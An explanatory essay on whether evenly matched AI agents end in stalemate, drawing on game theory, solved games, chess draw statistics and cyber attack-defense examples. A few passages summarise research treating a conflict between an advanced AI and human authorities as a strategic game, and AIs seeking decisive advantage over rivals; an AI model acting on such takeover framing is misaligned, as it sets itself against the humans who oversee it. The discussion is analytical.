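# Stalemate and victory between evenly matched AI agents

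## What "stalemate" means and the argument for it

Outside chess, a stalemate is a contest that neither side can win. People tend to expect one when the two sides are equally good. It is natural to expect the same of AI, since two rivals relying on equally strong AI systems should each be able to block whatever the other tries. The stalemate argument is that when two sides are equally able, matched in position and playing near their best, neither will win.

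Suppose an intruder uses an AI model to search for a way into a company's network, and the company runs a copy of the same model, on the same number of chips, to find and fix the weak spots first. Contests of roughly this kind exist. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), researchers set AI agents to attack and defend in 23 hacking competitions. Although the two copies are equally capable, the intruder may still get in, because it needs only one weak spot while the company has to fix them all, and the computers in the accounts department may not install a fix until Monday. If the intruder keeps trying for a year without success, and the company pays for its defense the whole time, it is not obvious whether to call that a stalemate or a victory for the company.

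The question matters now because attackers already use AI agents, and agents may soon do much of the defending. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a bulletin from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes intruders who use such frameworks to automate stages of real attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre foresees "blue" agents that defend networks at machine speed, Futurescot reports. Agents have also begun to bargain for people, over supplier contracts in PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) and over books that office workers wanted to give away in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), so contests between evenly matched agents could determine prices as well as whether break-ins succeed.

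### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from game theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines the field as the study of how strategic interactions among rational players produce outcomes, judged by the players' preferences. An interaction is strategic when one player's best choice depends on what the other does.

In that literature, an *agent* is anything that prefers some outcomes to others and chooses actions to bring about the ones it prefers. A chess player is an agent, and a state can be treated as one for many purposes. People who build AI use the word more narrowly, for software that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, such as a program that negotiates with suppliers for a buyer.

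An agent's *competence* is how reliably it finds the best available action, whatever position it is in. A grandmaster who starts a game without a queen is just as competent as usual, but may well lose.

*Resources* are what an agent can spend, such as money, time, troops, and computing power. A firm that runs a thousand copies of a model has more resources than a rival that runs ten copies of the same model, but is no more competent. The attack tools in CISA's bulletin mostly increase an intruder's resources. They speed up attacks and let an intruder try more organizations, but they don't change the intruder's techniques or the flaws targeted. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports a similar view from the British agency, that attacks have become faster and cheaper but none of the weaknesses that intruders exploit is new.

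*Position* covers the rest of an agent's situation: who moves first, what each side has to protect, and what each knows about the other. The company in the example has more to guard than the intruder. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a mathematical model of how an AI developer should time the release of a powerful system, the defender must detect a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which protects only the users who install it. AI helps more with some of the attacker's and defender's steps than with others, so the model gives each player a list of abilities instead of a single score. "Equally able" can therefore mean that both sides run the same AI or that both are equally good at the tasks they face, and the first does not guarantee the second.

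A *zero-sum game* is a contest in which whatever one side gains, the other loses. Two people playing poker for money is an example, since every dollar one player wins is a dollar the other loses. A buyer and a seller are not in a zero-sum game, because both lose the sale if they fail to agree. *The Oracle's Gambit* treats attacker and defender as players in a zero-sum game.

An *equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each side, where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose a company has two servers and can watch only one each night, and an intruder can try only one. If the intruder picks the unwatched server, it gains a point and the company loses one. If it picks the watched server, it loses a point and the company gains one. Either side will lose on average if its opponent can predict its choices, so both should choose by tossing a coin. These coin tosses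 are the equilibrium, and each side's average score is zero.

Now suppose an unopposed break-in at one server is worth three points, while both sides' skill stays the same. If the company watches this more valuable server with probability *p*, an intruder who tries it gets 3 − 4*p* on average, and an intruder who tries the other server gets 2*p* − 1. The company does best when these averages are equal, at *p* = 2/3, and the intruder then averages a third of a point per night whichever server it tries. (The intruder's own best plan is to try the valuable server only one night in three.) Both sides are playing perfectly and the situation is an equilibrium, but the intruder is winning, so an equilibrium can favor one side.

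### Five outcomes, one word

People use "stalemate" for at least five different results. They differ in who pays and in whether anyone wins.

A **draw** is a contest that ends with no winner. Two careful adults playing tic-tac-toe will always draw. In chess, where the word "stalemate" comes from, a stalemate is a draw that occurs when the player to move is not in check but has no legal move. It often saves the side that was losing, so it is poor evidence that the two positions were equal.

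**Even odds of winning** means only that each side has the same chance of winning. It doesn't follow that neither side will win, though that is an easy mistake to make. In the first version of the server game, the intruder and the company are exactly matched, yet every night one of them wins and the other loses. The average payoff of zero is taken over many nights. If the contest happens only once and the prize is control of the company, the loser loses everything, and the average doesn't reduce that loss.

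A **deadlock** is a contest that continues without either side winning, while harming both sides and sometimes outsiders too. Two airlines are in a deadlock if they sell tickets below cost on the same route year after year and neither is willing to leave. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether the future will belong to one superintelligent AI or to several. They judge several to be safer for humanity, but worry about "long-term ineffectual warfare" among them, with people as the civilian casualties.

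**Deterrence** holds when neither side attacks because each expects to lose more than it would gain. Two states with nuclear arsenals are the usual example. Both pay to keep their weapons ready, but they avoid the losses of a war, and neither wins. The peace depends on what each side expects, which can change even if their abilities don't. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a confrontation between an advanced AI and human authorities as a game that can have two equilibria, one where both sides attack and one where neither does. The peaceful equilibrium exists only if the AI expects to do worse by fighting than by cooperating. If it expects to do equally well either way, the humans have reason to move against it first, and conflict is the only equilibrium.

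A **settlement** is a deal that both sides prefer to fighting on. Say two firms claim the same $10 million contract, each has an even chance in court, and each would spend $2 million on lawyers. Going to court is worth $3 million to each on average ($5 million minus legal costs), while splitting the contract evenly gives each $5 million. An even split has no winner, but some settlements do. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on bargaining between AIs, argues that even agents with completely incompatible goals should prefer a suitably weighted lottery to a destructive fight, and a lottery produces a winner. The exception is when each agent values the other's losses for their own sake, because then the damage of a war is no longer something both want to avoid.

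The conclusion of the stalemate argument is that neither side wins. Draws, deadlocks, deterrence and settlements that divide the prize all fit that description. Settlements in which the sides gamble for the prize do not, and neither do even odds of winning.

### The five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs like this.

1. The two sides are equally able, and both play near their best.
2. Their positions and resources match.
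3. Neither side gains a decisive edge by moving first or by surprise.
4. There is an undecided outcome that each side can hold, whatever the other does.
5. The match lasts as long as the contest does.

Therefore neither side wins.

The argument works by elimination. If one side won, the loser must have blundered, started from a worse position, moved too late, had no defensible middle ground to retreat to, or fallen behind along the way. Each premise rules out one of these possibilities.

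The fourth premise, which people most often leave out, is that the contest has an undecided state and a side can stay in it by its own efforts even while its opponent tries to force a decision. Without this premise, the other four establish only even odds. Two identical tennis players, both fresh and in form, will still produce a winner because the rules of tennis don't allow a draw. Network defense is an awkward case. If the intruder never gets in, the undecided state is also the company's victory, and the two sides could honestly disagree about whether the match was a stalemate.

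The argument depends heavily on the fifth premise in a ten-year rivalry between two states, where each side replaces its AI systems several times and any replacement could leave the two sides unevenly matched. The premise hardly matters in a negotiation that lasts an hour.

### Equal competence and perfect competence

The first premise requires that the sides be equal and that they play well. Equality matters less to the argument, since two exactly equal players can both be far from perfect play. *Perfect play* means always choosing a move that secures the best result obtainable against an opponent who does the same. Mathematicians have worked it out completely for some games, which they call solved.

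Games between two equally matched chess beginners usually end with a winner, because one of them eventually leaves a queen where the other can take it. Suppose, as a rough model, that each player makes 40 moves, each move has a 1-in-20 chance of being a blunder, and any blunder loses the game. The chance that all 80 moves pass without a blunder is 0.95 to the 80th power, or less than 2 percent. With a blunder rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance is about 92 percent. In this model, equal players reliably reach an undecided result only if they rarely blunder.

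A longer game also makes a blunder more likely. If the strong pair play 8,000 moves instead of 80, their chance of a game without blunders drops to about 3 in 10,000. Players often survive real blunders, so these figures overstate the risk, but the longer the contest, the closer to their best both sides must play to avoid a decisive mistake. Two AI agents probing and patching a network around the clock may make a very large number of moves.

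Even a perfect player can lose from a bad starting position. In chess, a lone king facing a king and queen, with the stronger side to move, loses within ten moves against correct play, whatever the defender does. Similarly, if a flawless defender starts work on a network the day after an intruder has copied the administrator's passwords, the defender's best move may only limit the damage.

### The case against

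Many people who think about strong AI expect nearly the opposite of a stalemate. They think a small difference in timing, resources or position can decide the outcome between strong players precisely because the players are strong. A beginner with a slight advantage loses it about half the time, while an expert rarely does. As skill rises, the side with the worse position is less likely to be saved by luck or its opponent's mistakes, so the result depends increasingly on how the contest was set up.

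Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give this view a simple mathematical form. They imagine two AIs that need the same time to grow capable enough to act, with the second starting some time after the first. Write *AT* for the time it takes to prepare an attack, *DT* for the time it takes to prepare a defense, and *LT* for the second AI's lag. The first AI ends up alone whenever

*AT* < *LT* + *DT*.

Suppose that an attack takes six days to prepare and a defense takes five. If the two AIs start together, each defense is ready a day before the attack and both survive. If the second AI starts two days late, the attack comes on day six, a day before its defense is ready, and it is permanently eliminated. If defense takes longer than attack, even a simultaneous start does not save the second AI.

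*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader version called the dominance doctrine, which considers growth as well as timing. On this view, once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, a small lead widens by itself until the leader has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its preferred outcomes on all rivals and keep doing so. This challenges the fifth premise more than the other four.

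A defender of the stalemate argument can correctly reply that the two-day example violates the second premise, since one side had a head start. That reply is a little too easy, because no two real rivals start on the same day with the same means. The serious disagreement is about how far apart two strong sides can be before the one that is behind can no longer hold out. In the timing model, almost any gap is too large, partly because the model assumes that an attack permanently disables any rival that is not yet ready. This assumption rules out both half-successful attacks and retaliation, and anyone who expects deterrence between equals will want a model that includes retaliation.

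## What perfect play leads to in game theory

Game theorists have proved exact results about perfect play by both sides, at least in contests simple enough to write down as a list of rules. Some of these results support the stalemate argument. Others show that in some games one of two perfect players always wins, even though the loser makes no mistakes.

### Zermelo's theorem

The oldest result goes back to a 1913 paper by the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo about games like chess and checkers, where two players take turns, nothing depends on luck and both can see the whole position. In its modern form, his theorem is that in every such game with a finite number of positions, either the first player can force a win, the second player can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. A player can *force* a result if they have a plan that secures it against every possible reply.

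Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, correct several popular accounts of Zermelo's paper. Zermelo allowed for the possibility that the player who moves first is in a losing position from the start, although one popular account says he proved that this player can't lose. He also counted a game that goes on forever as a draw. That makes little difference in chess, but between two firms or two armies such a contest would be a damaging deadlock.

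The easiest way to see why the theorem holds is *backward induction*, which means working back from the end of the game. (Zermelo didn't use it himself.) Suppose Ann moves first and plays left or right, then Bob makes one choice and the game ends.

| Ann plays | Bob chooses between | Bob's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Ann wins, or a draw | A draw |
| Right | Ann wins, or Bob wins | Bob wins |

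Ann can work out the last column before she moves, so she plays left and the game ends in a draw. If the draw in the top row were a win for Ann instead, she would still play left, but she would win whatever Bob did, even though neither player's skill had changed.

Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, applied the same procedure to a real game, starting from full boards and moving back one turn at a time. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leaves the opponent in a losing position. It is a draw if no move does that but at least one leads to a draw. Otherwise it is a loss. The label on the opening position is the result of perfect play. Games in which positions can repeat, such as chess, need an extra rule that any position never labelled a win or a loss is a draw.

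With perfect play from the opening position, chess is a win for White, a win for Black, or a draw, but nobody has worked out which. Zermelo remarked that an exact answer would make chess "lose the character of a game".

### Solved games

Solving a game means working out whether its opening position is a win, a loss or a draw under perfect play. Tic-tac-toe is a draw. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) showed that checkers is too, after work that began in 1989. Checkers has about 500 billion billion possible positions. The team worked backward to label all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the opening until the lines of play reached those positions. Their program never loses from the starting position, whichever color it plays. Checkers experts had expected a draw for decades. Marion Tinsley, whom the team considered the greatest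 player ever, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991.

Connect Four is a win for the first player under perfect play, although its similarity to checkers might suggest a stalemate. In both games, two players take turns and everything is visible. Connect Four players drop discs into a grid, and the winning plan starts in the middle column. According to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Connect Four* (2009), any other opening allows the second player to force a draw. Böck found that against the best defense, the win comes with the 41st disc on a board that holds 42. Someone watching two perfect players would see 40 moves without a winner and might reasonably expect a draw.

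Nim is a still simpler game. Players take turns removing one or more objects from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last object wins. The first player can force a win from piles of 3, 4 and 5, and the second player can from piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7. Each pile can be split into fours, twos and ones, so that 3 is 2 + 1 and 5 is 4 + 1. A position is balanced if the fours, the twos and the ones each appear an even number of times. Every move from a balanced position unbalances it, and every unbalanced position can be balanced in one move. An empty table is balanced, so a player who leaves a balanced position after every move will eventually take the last object.

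Splitting the Nim piles 1-3-5-7 into powers of two gives four ones, two twos and two fours. Each appears an even number of times, so the position is balanced and the player to move loses against perfect play. The piles 3-4-5 contain only one two, so the player to move can win by taking two objects from the pile of 3, which balances the position. Both starting positions look fair to someone who doesn't know the rule.

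Collapsi, a game released in 2025, begins with a deal that varies from game to game, after which both players can see everything. In *Collapsi is strongly solved*, Young (2025) found that the first player can force a win in 77.7 percent of deals and the second player in all the rest. The deal therefore decides the result between perfect players, though reaching it may take up to 14 turns. Reversing the goal of a game can also change the winner. In *Misere Connect Four is Solved*, Steele and Larremore (2024) found that in the version where connecting four loses, the second player wins on the standard board, while other board sizes and line lengths can favor either player or neither.

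In a game with a forced win, better play eventually leads to fewer draws, because a draw is possible only if the player with the winning plan fails to carry it out. Such plans can be very hard to find, so two strong but imperfect players could draw such a game for years. In checkers, the known winning sequence from one ten-piece position runs to 279 turns. *The square achievement game on n × n boards* (2026) covers a 5-by-5 board where players compete to complete a square. The first player can force a win there. After 104 of the possible pairs of opening replies, a computer found no win within eight moves made up entirely of threats, so in those cases the winning plan includes a move that threatens nothing.

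### Hex and strategy stealing

In Hex, two equally skilled players cannot draw. Ann and Bob take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, usually 11 by 11. Ann wins by connecting the top edge to the bottom, and Bob wins by connecting left to right.

Gale (1979) proved in *The Game of Hex and the Brouwer Fixed-Point Theorem* that a full Hex board always contains a winning chain. The proof follows a path along the lines between cells, starting at a corner where one of Ann's edges meets one of Bob's and keeping Ann's stones on one side and Bob's on the other. Three cells meet at every junction, so the path has exactly one way to continue and never returns to a junction it has passed. It must therefore end at another corner, and the stones along one side of it then connect one player's two edges. This means a player can block an opponent only by completing a chain of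 their own.

That rules out a draw, and an argument called *strategy stealing* identifies the winner. Lagarias and Sleator present it in *Who Wins Misère Hex?* and credit the mathematician John Nash. Ann moves first.

1. Hex is finite and can't end in a draw, so by Zermelo's theorem either Ann or Bob can force a win.
2. Suppose that it is Bob, and that he has a winning plan for the player who moves second.
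3. Ann puts her first stone anywhere. She then ignores it and follows Bob's plan herself, turned to fit her edges, as if she had moved second.
4. If the plan ever requires the cell where the ignored stone sits, she already has that cell. She plays anywhere else and ignores the new stone instead.
5. An extra stone of one's own never does any harm in Hex, so the plan works for Ann and she wins.
6. Ann and Bob can't both win, so Bob never had such a plan. Ann is the player who can force a win.

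The proof doesn't show what Ann's winning plan is. According to *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards* (2026), mathematicians have explicit winning strategies only for fairly small boards, so on a large board, two real players of equal strength each have some chance of winning. But if two copies of a perfect program played each other, the copy that moved first would win every time.

The strategy-stealing argument works only if an extra move never hurts. In chess it can, because some positions are lost only because the player has to move, so the argument doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply to misère Hex, where a player who connects their two edges loses. Lagarias and Sleator show that the first player wins misère Hex on boards with an even number of rows, and the second player wins on boards with an odd number.

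With perfect play, whoever starts an ordinary game of Hex wins. If Ann and Bob both play perfectly and toss a coin to decide who starts, each has an even chance of winning before the toss, and its result decides the game.

### The minimax theorem

Zermelo's theorem requires that both players see everything, so it doesn't cover rock-paper-scissors, where they choose at the same moment, or poker, where they can't see each other's cards. In these games, as in the server game from the previous section, a predictable player loses on average. The remedy is a *mixed strategy*, which means choosing at random with set probabilities.

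John von Neumann worked out what mixed strategies can achieve in a paper of 1928. Zermelo and the mathematicians who extended his work had mostly asked how quickly a winning player can win. Von Neumann, as Schwalbe and Walker put the contrast, asked how a player should behave to get a good result. His minimax theorem covers every zero-sum game with two players and a finite number of options. Write *E*(*x*, *y*) for Ann's average gain when she uses mixed strategy *x* and Bob uses mixed strategy *y*. Then there is a number *v*, the value of the game, such that

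max over *x* of [min over *y* of *E*(*x*, *y*)] = min over *y* of [max over *x* of *E*(*x*, *y*)] = *v*.

The left side is the highest average payoff Ann can guarantee herself if Bob learns her probabilities before choosing his own. The right side is the lowest average Bob can hold her to if she learns his first. Without random choices, the two can be far apart. In rock-paper-scissors, Ann loses every round if she has to announce her move and wins every round if Bob has to announce his. When both can randomize, the two sides are equal.

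This matters when rivals run the same AI model, because each could predict the other's strategy by consulting its own copy. In this kind of game, a player using the best mixed strategy loses nothing if its rival predicts that strategy, as long as its random draws stay secret.

The value of a game can be nonzero. In the lopsided version of the server game, the value to the intruder was a third of a point per night. But in a *symmetric* game, where both players have the same options and trading seats just trades the payoffs, the value is always zero. To prove this, suppose the game is worth *v* to Ann. Bob gains whatever she loses, so it is worth −*v* to Bob. If they trade seats, the game is worth −*v* to Ann. But the seats are identical, so trading them can't change what the game is worth to her. Therefore *v* = −*v*, and *v* = 0.

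If a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, a value of zero means that perfect players are equally likely to win. Two identical players have even chances in a symmetric game even if they both play badly, because they are equally likely to profit from a mistake. Perfect play in such a game also guarantees an average score of at least zero against any opponent.

### Why a value of zero doesn't mean a draw

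In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy is to play each option a third of the time. Three of the nine equally likely combinations are ties, so two rounds in three have a winner. Wins and losses average out to zero, as in the even version of the server game. The next table shows how little one can infer from the value about whether anyone wins.

| Game | Value | How often perfect play produces a winner |
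|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 0 | Never |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0 | Two rounds in three |
| Hex, with a coin toss for the first move | 0 | Always |

Repeating the game doesn't necessarily lead to a draw either. Suppose Ann and Bob each have $10 and play rock-paper-scissors for $1 a round until one of them is broke. Every round is fair, yet one of them will end up with all the money, after about 150 rounds on average. The average result per round evens out over many rounds, but the gap between their total wins tends to grow, and a gap of 10 ends the game.

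Poker adds hidden information. In a simplified version, Ann and Bob each put $1 in the pot, and Bob holds a middling card. Ann draws a card that only she can see, and it is equally likely to beat Bob's or lose to it. She can then bet another dollar. If she does, Bob must match it or give up the pot.

If Ann bets only with high cards, Bob will learn to give up every time, and she breaks even. If she bets with every card, he will match every bet, and she breaks even again. Her best strategy is to bet with every high card and bluff with one low card in three, and Bob's is to match two bets in three. She then makes 33 cents a hand on average, because only she knows her card. If they take turns in the two roles, the game becomes symmetric and its value is zero, although one of them still wins at least a dollar on every hand.

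In larger games of this kind, such as full poker, researchers look for strategies close to an equilibrium (*Strongly Solving 2048 4x3*, 2025) rather than labeling positions as wins and losses. AI systems play some of these games very well. In Stratego, where players can't see which enemy piece is which, an AI called Ataraxos beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 games to 1, with four draws, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). The two weren't equals, so the score isn't evidence about evenly matched players, but it does show that strong play with hidden information is possible beyond toy examples.

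The Colonel Blotto game is closer to war. Two commanders each secretly divide 100 troops among three battlefields. The larger force takes each field, and whoever takes more fields wins. A commander who sends 34, 33 and 33 loses to one who sends 0, 50 and 50. That plan loses to 1, 51 and 48, which loses to 50, 0 and 50. Every fixed plan can be beaten, because an opponent who knows the plan can concede its most heavily defended field and send more troops to each of the other two. Both commanders therefore have to randomize. The game is symmetric, so its value is zero, but unless they happen to send equal numbers to the same field, one of them takes two fields and wins. When both play perfectly, the winner is the one whose random choice happened to match up better.

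### Which premises the theorems support

If two sides in a zero-sum contest have equal ability and matching positions, and moving first gives no decisive advantage, the contest is symmetric and each side has an equal chance of winning.

The theorems don't generally support the premise that each side can hold an undecided outcome whatever the other does. When everything is visible, Zermelo's theorem implies that perfect players will draw if the rules allow a draw and neither side has a forced win from the opening position. Otherwise, one of them will win. Equal skill doesn't determine which case applies.

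When moves are hidden or simultaneous, a game can allow ties and have no first mover, yet still give neither player a way to force a tie. Rock-paper-scissors is an example. Suppose each player had a fourth option, "stop", which ended the round in a tie whatever the other player did. Either player could then force a tie, and two perfect players who cared most about not losing could stop every time. The premise requires something like this option, which a rival in a real conflict may or may not have. A state with a secure border comes close to having it, but a company that has to stay connected to the internet can't end the contest on its own.

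The theorems also assume that the rules and payoffs stay fixed throughout the game, so they can't support the premise that two rivals will stay evenly matched. The proof that the value is zero doesn't carry over to contests where both sides can gain, such as most negotiations.

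## Chess and the rise of draws as players improve

The clearest evidence for the stalemate argument comes from chess. Nobody has solved the game, but most experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw, and draws have become more common as players have improved. In *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess*, Qi (2026) puts the draw rate at up to 65 to 75 percent among elite human players and 95 percent among the top chess programs.

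### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players send each other their moves and have days to think about each one. Their international federation lets them consult engines, so each game is in effect between two people relying on AI of about the same strength. Nickel (2025) estimates in *Not all draws are the same* that about 98 percent of games in many tournaments now end in draws.

The 33rd world championship final lasted from November 2022 to August 2025, and 126 of its 136 games were drawn, according to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025). All ten wins came about because the former champion A. S. Dronov died during the event. The ten players who gained those wins drew all their other games and now share the title. Tani (2026) reported, under the same title, that 54 percent of the games in the next final had finished, all in draws.

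The high draw rate in correspondence chess is recent. Hans Berliner won the fifth World Correspondence Chess Championship with a score of +12, meaning twelve more wins than losses. Jon Edwards won the 32nd with +2, and one of those wins came from a clerical error, as he recounts in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023). When Edwards later checked his best games from earlier decades with modern engines, he found serious mistakes in almost all of them. Players used to win because their opponents made such mistakes, which engines now catch.

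Skill may not fully explain the rise in draws, because human players can agree to a draw and often do so out of caution. Qi found that games in March 2026 between very highly rated players had fewer draws than usual for that level. He attributes this partly to the Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world title. A win there is worth much more than a draw, and players who need a win take risks even from a level position.

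### Engines playing themselves

A chess engine playing itself is exactly as strong as its opponent, so researchers can vary its strength and measure how the draw rate changes. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) did this with weakened versions of Stockfish, a leading engine. Draws rose from 1.1 percent of games at the weakest of three settings to 16.2 percent at the strongest. The researchers did not find the same pattern when they repeated the work on different hardware with newly written software, so this is only weak evidence that draws become more common as players improve.

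An older experiment is more informative. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) used AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learns a game entirely by playing against itself. They trained it from scratch on classical chess and on nine variants, each with one small change to the rules. AlphaZero then played itself 10,000 times at one second a move and 1,000 times at one minute a move in each version. It chose the first ten moves on each side partly at random, because otherwise every game would have been nearly the same.

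In all ten versions, draws were more common and White's score was lower with the longer thinking time. White's score counts a win as one point and a draw as half a point. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that perfect play may lead to a draw in every version. The table shows five of the versions. Its last column is the percentage of games White won minus the percentage Black won, which is twice the distance between White's score and 50 percent.

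| Version | White's score, 1 second a move | White's score, 1 minute a move | White's lead in wins at 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | 51.8% | 50.8% | 1.6 points |
| Pawns can move backward | 51.1% | 50.1% | 0.2 points |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 53.0% | 51.1% | 2.2 points |
| No castling | 53.3% | 51.3% | 2.6 points |
| Torpedo | 56.8% | 54.0% | 8.0 points |

In torpedo chess, pawns can advance two squares on any move, not only their first. When the same program played both sides with a minute to think, White still won 8 more games in every 100 than Black, so at least 8 in 100 had a winner. White's only advantage was moving first. Tomašev and colleagues think variants like this one may be harder to play well. If so, White's lead would keep shrinking with more thinking time, but their data stop at one minute.

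The stalemate rule in chess has little effect on how often games are drawn. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, a later journal version of the study, compares classical chess with a variant that scores stalemate as a win. The variant had 2.4 percent fewer draws at one second a move and 0.8 percent fewer at one minute. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who worked on the study, concluded that a defender can almost always reach a draw some other way.

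### The drawing margin

A chess player can be clearly ahead and still have no way to win. For example, a king and bishop can't checkmate a lone king, so a player who is a bishop ahead may have to accept a draw. A player in trouble can sometimes keep giving check until the same position has occurred three times and the rules allow a draw. Qi simulated a rule that penalized either player for repeating positions, and White's first-move advantage grew significantly because Black had lost a way to draw.

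The *drawing margin* is how large an advantage a side can hold without being able to turn it into a win. Stockfish's evaluations give a rough measure of it. *Interpretation of the Stockfish evaluation* says a score of 0.0 means a draw is nearly certain, and a score of 1.0 means the side ahead has a 50 percent chance of winning. Qi reports that engines score the starting position between 0.22 and 0.25 in White's favor, which is only about a quarter of the advantage White needs for a 50 percent chance of winning.

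A slightly weaker player can still draw if the total damage stays within the margin. As a rough model, suppose that White starts 0.25 ahead and wins if the lead reaches 1.0, and that each of Black's moves gives away 0.005 more than White's. After 60 moves White's lead has grown to 0.55, and the game is a draw. If each of Black's moves gave away 0.02 more than White's instead, the lead would pass 1.0 before move 40 and White would win. A long run of draws is therefore weak evidence that two players are equally good.

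The rules set the size of the drawing margin, so it stays the same as players improve and make smaller mistakes. Better play by both sides therefore produces more draws if the starting advantage is within the margin, and more wins for the side that is ahead if it is outside.

Tomašev and colleagues found apparent examples of both when they started AlphaZero from particular openings. The King's Gambit gives Black a substantial advantage, but most preliminary games with longer thinking times still ended in draws. The Chigorin Defence, an opening for Black, looks unsound in the variant where pawns can move sideways. AlphaZero scored 100 percent against it in that variant, in a small sample of games at one minute a move.

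### Starting near the edge

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) is a competition between engines that ends each season with a 100-game match, the superfinal. If these games began from the normal starting position, nearly all of them would be draws. The organizers avoid this by starting the games from unbalanced openings.

For the 2025 superfinal, the team that chose the openings had two engines analyze hundreds of candidates and picked 50, according to Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025). The openings average about eight moves, and most leave one side ahead by 0.90 to 1.10. The team describes them as "on the edge of a win and a draw". The engines play each opening twice, swapping colors, so each gets the better side once. They have almost no control over which openings they play, as *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) notes of the previous match.

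Stockfish won all the superfinals in this table, which uses results published by Chessdom.

| Season ended | Opponent | Stockfish wins | Draws | Stockfish losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | AllieStein | 14 | 81 | 5 |
| August 2021 | Leela Chess Zero | 19 | 74 | 7 |
| October 2023 | Leela Chess Zero | 27 | 50 | 23 |
| January 2025 | Leela Chess Zero | 35 | 47 | 18 |
| September 2025 | Leela Chess Zero | 36 | 43 | 21 |
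| April 2026 | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 |

Draws fell by more than half over a period in which engines became stronger, most likely because the openings became more unbalanced. A widening gap between Stockfish and its rivals can't be the main reason, since Stockfish also lost far more games at the end of the period than at the beginning.

Individual games show how much the result depends on the opening. According to *Season 28 superfinal games 21-30* (2025), White won six times in games 21 to 30 of the 2025 superfinal and Black never won. One of the six wins came only because Leela ran out of time in a level position. Games 27 and 28 began from the same line of the Sicilian Defence, and each engine won when it had White.

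An opening well inside the drawing margin produces two draws, and one far outside it gives each engine one win. Either way the pair of games ends level, even if one engine is slightly better. Near the edge of the margin, a small difference in skill can change the result. In the rough model above, a slightly weaker engine with Black starts 1.0 behind, falls further back and loses. With White it starts 1.0 ahead, but its lead shrinks to 0.7 and it only draws. Organizers therefore need starting positions that make wins possible, so that skill can determine which engine wins more games.

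This matters for rivals outside chess who rely on evenly matched AI. If one of them starts with an advantage close to the drawing margin, a slightly better model or a slightly faster response could decide the contest, but the same difference might have no effect if they started level. An army that needs a large local superiority to break through a prepared line faces something like a drawing margin, although nobody can measure it as precisely as an engine evaluates a chess position.

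Correspondence players have begun to try similar remedies. One tournament uses unbalanced openings like TCEC's, according to a post in Uski's forum thread, *ICCF tries to value draws*. Nickel describes another event, which began in November 2025, where a win earns five points and a loss earns none. In a draw, the player with more pieces left gets three points and the opponent gets one, or each gets two if they are level. An advantage too small to win a game can therefore still decide the tournament.

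### Go and the limits of the analogy

Go is as deep a game as chess, but its usual rules make draws almost impossible. Players place stones on a grid to surround territory, and the higher score wins. Black moves first, so White receives extra points, usually 6.5 or 7.5. Nobody can score half a point on the board, so the totals can't be equal. If White received a whole number of points, ties would be possible but probably rare. A commenter in the forum thread *Chess variants made with help from alpha zero article* guesses offhand that 1 or 2 percent of games would be tied if White received 7 points.

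Go has no drawing margin when White's compensation includes a half point, so a player who finishes half a point behind loses. Suppose that perfect play gives Black exactly seven more points than White on the board. White would win every perfect game with compensation of 7.5, and Black would win every one with 6.5. As two equal players approached perfect play, the winner would depend more and more on the compensation set by the rules, and draws wouldn't become more common.

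So the rise of draws in chess depends on the rules as well as the players' skill. Both sides also start with the same pieces and can't buy more, which may not be true of real rivals. TCEC's results show how quickly draws become less common when the starting position isn't balanced.

Chess players also both see the whole board, and each gets a move to answer every threat. An intruder who has been inside a company's network for weeks, however, may have made dozens of moves before the defender makes one. Knowing something the other side doesn't can be an advantage even against a perfect opponent, as in the simplified poker game.

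Chess also has no equivalent of new weapons. Players have studied the same rules for centuries, and today's draws depend on that knowledge and on engines trained for this one game. When professionals in Chennai tried chess without castling in January 2020, 89 percent of the games had a winner, Tomašev and colleagues report. These were fast games, which tend to be more decisive anyway, but the players also had no experience with the new rule. Both sides met that rule at the same time, whereas in a conflict one side may get a new weapon months before the other.

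A chess game can also end for lack of progress, since the rules allow a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. In the 32nd championship final, Edwards maneuvered for 37 moves before his opponent, Sergey Osipov, pushed a pawn that Edwards wanted to lure forward. Edwards believed he could force the next pawn move too, but it would have taken more than 50 moves, so he tried a different plan and the game was drawn. No such rule limits a state or a company that is slowly wearing down a rival. It can keep up the pressure for as long as it can afford to, so a contest that would be drawn in chess may become a long deadlock or a late win.

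## The offense-defense balance when both sides grow stronger

Unlike chess players, companies and states can add to their strength during a contest by buying more chips, running more copies of an AI model or building more drones. Even if both sides double their efforts and stay exactly matched, this growth can change who wins. In some contests it helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

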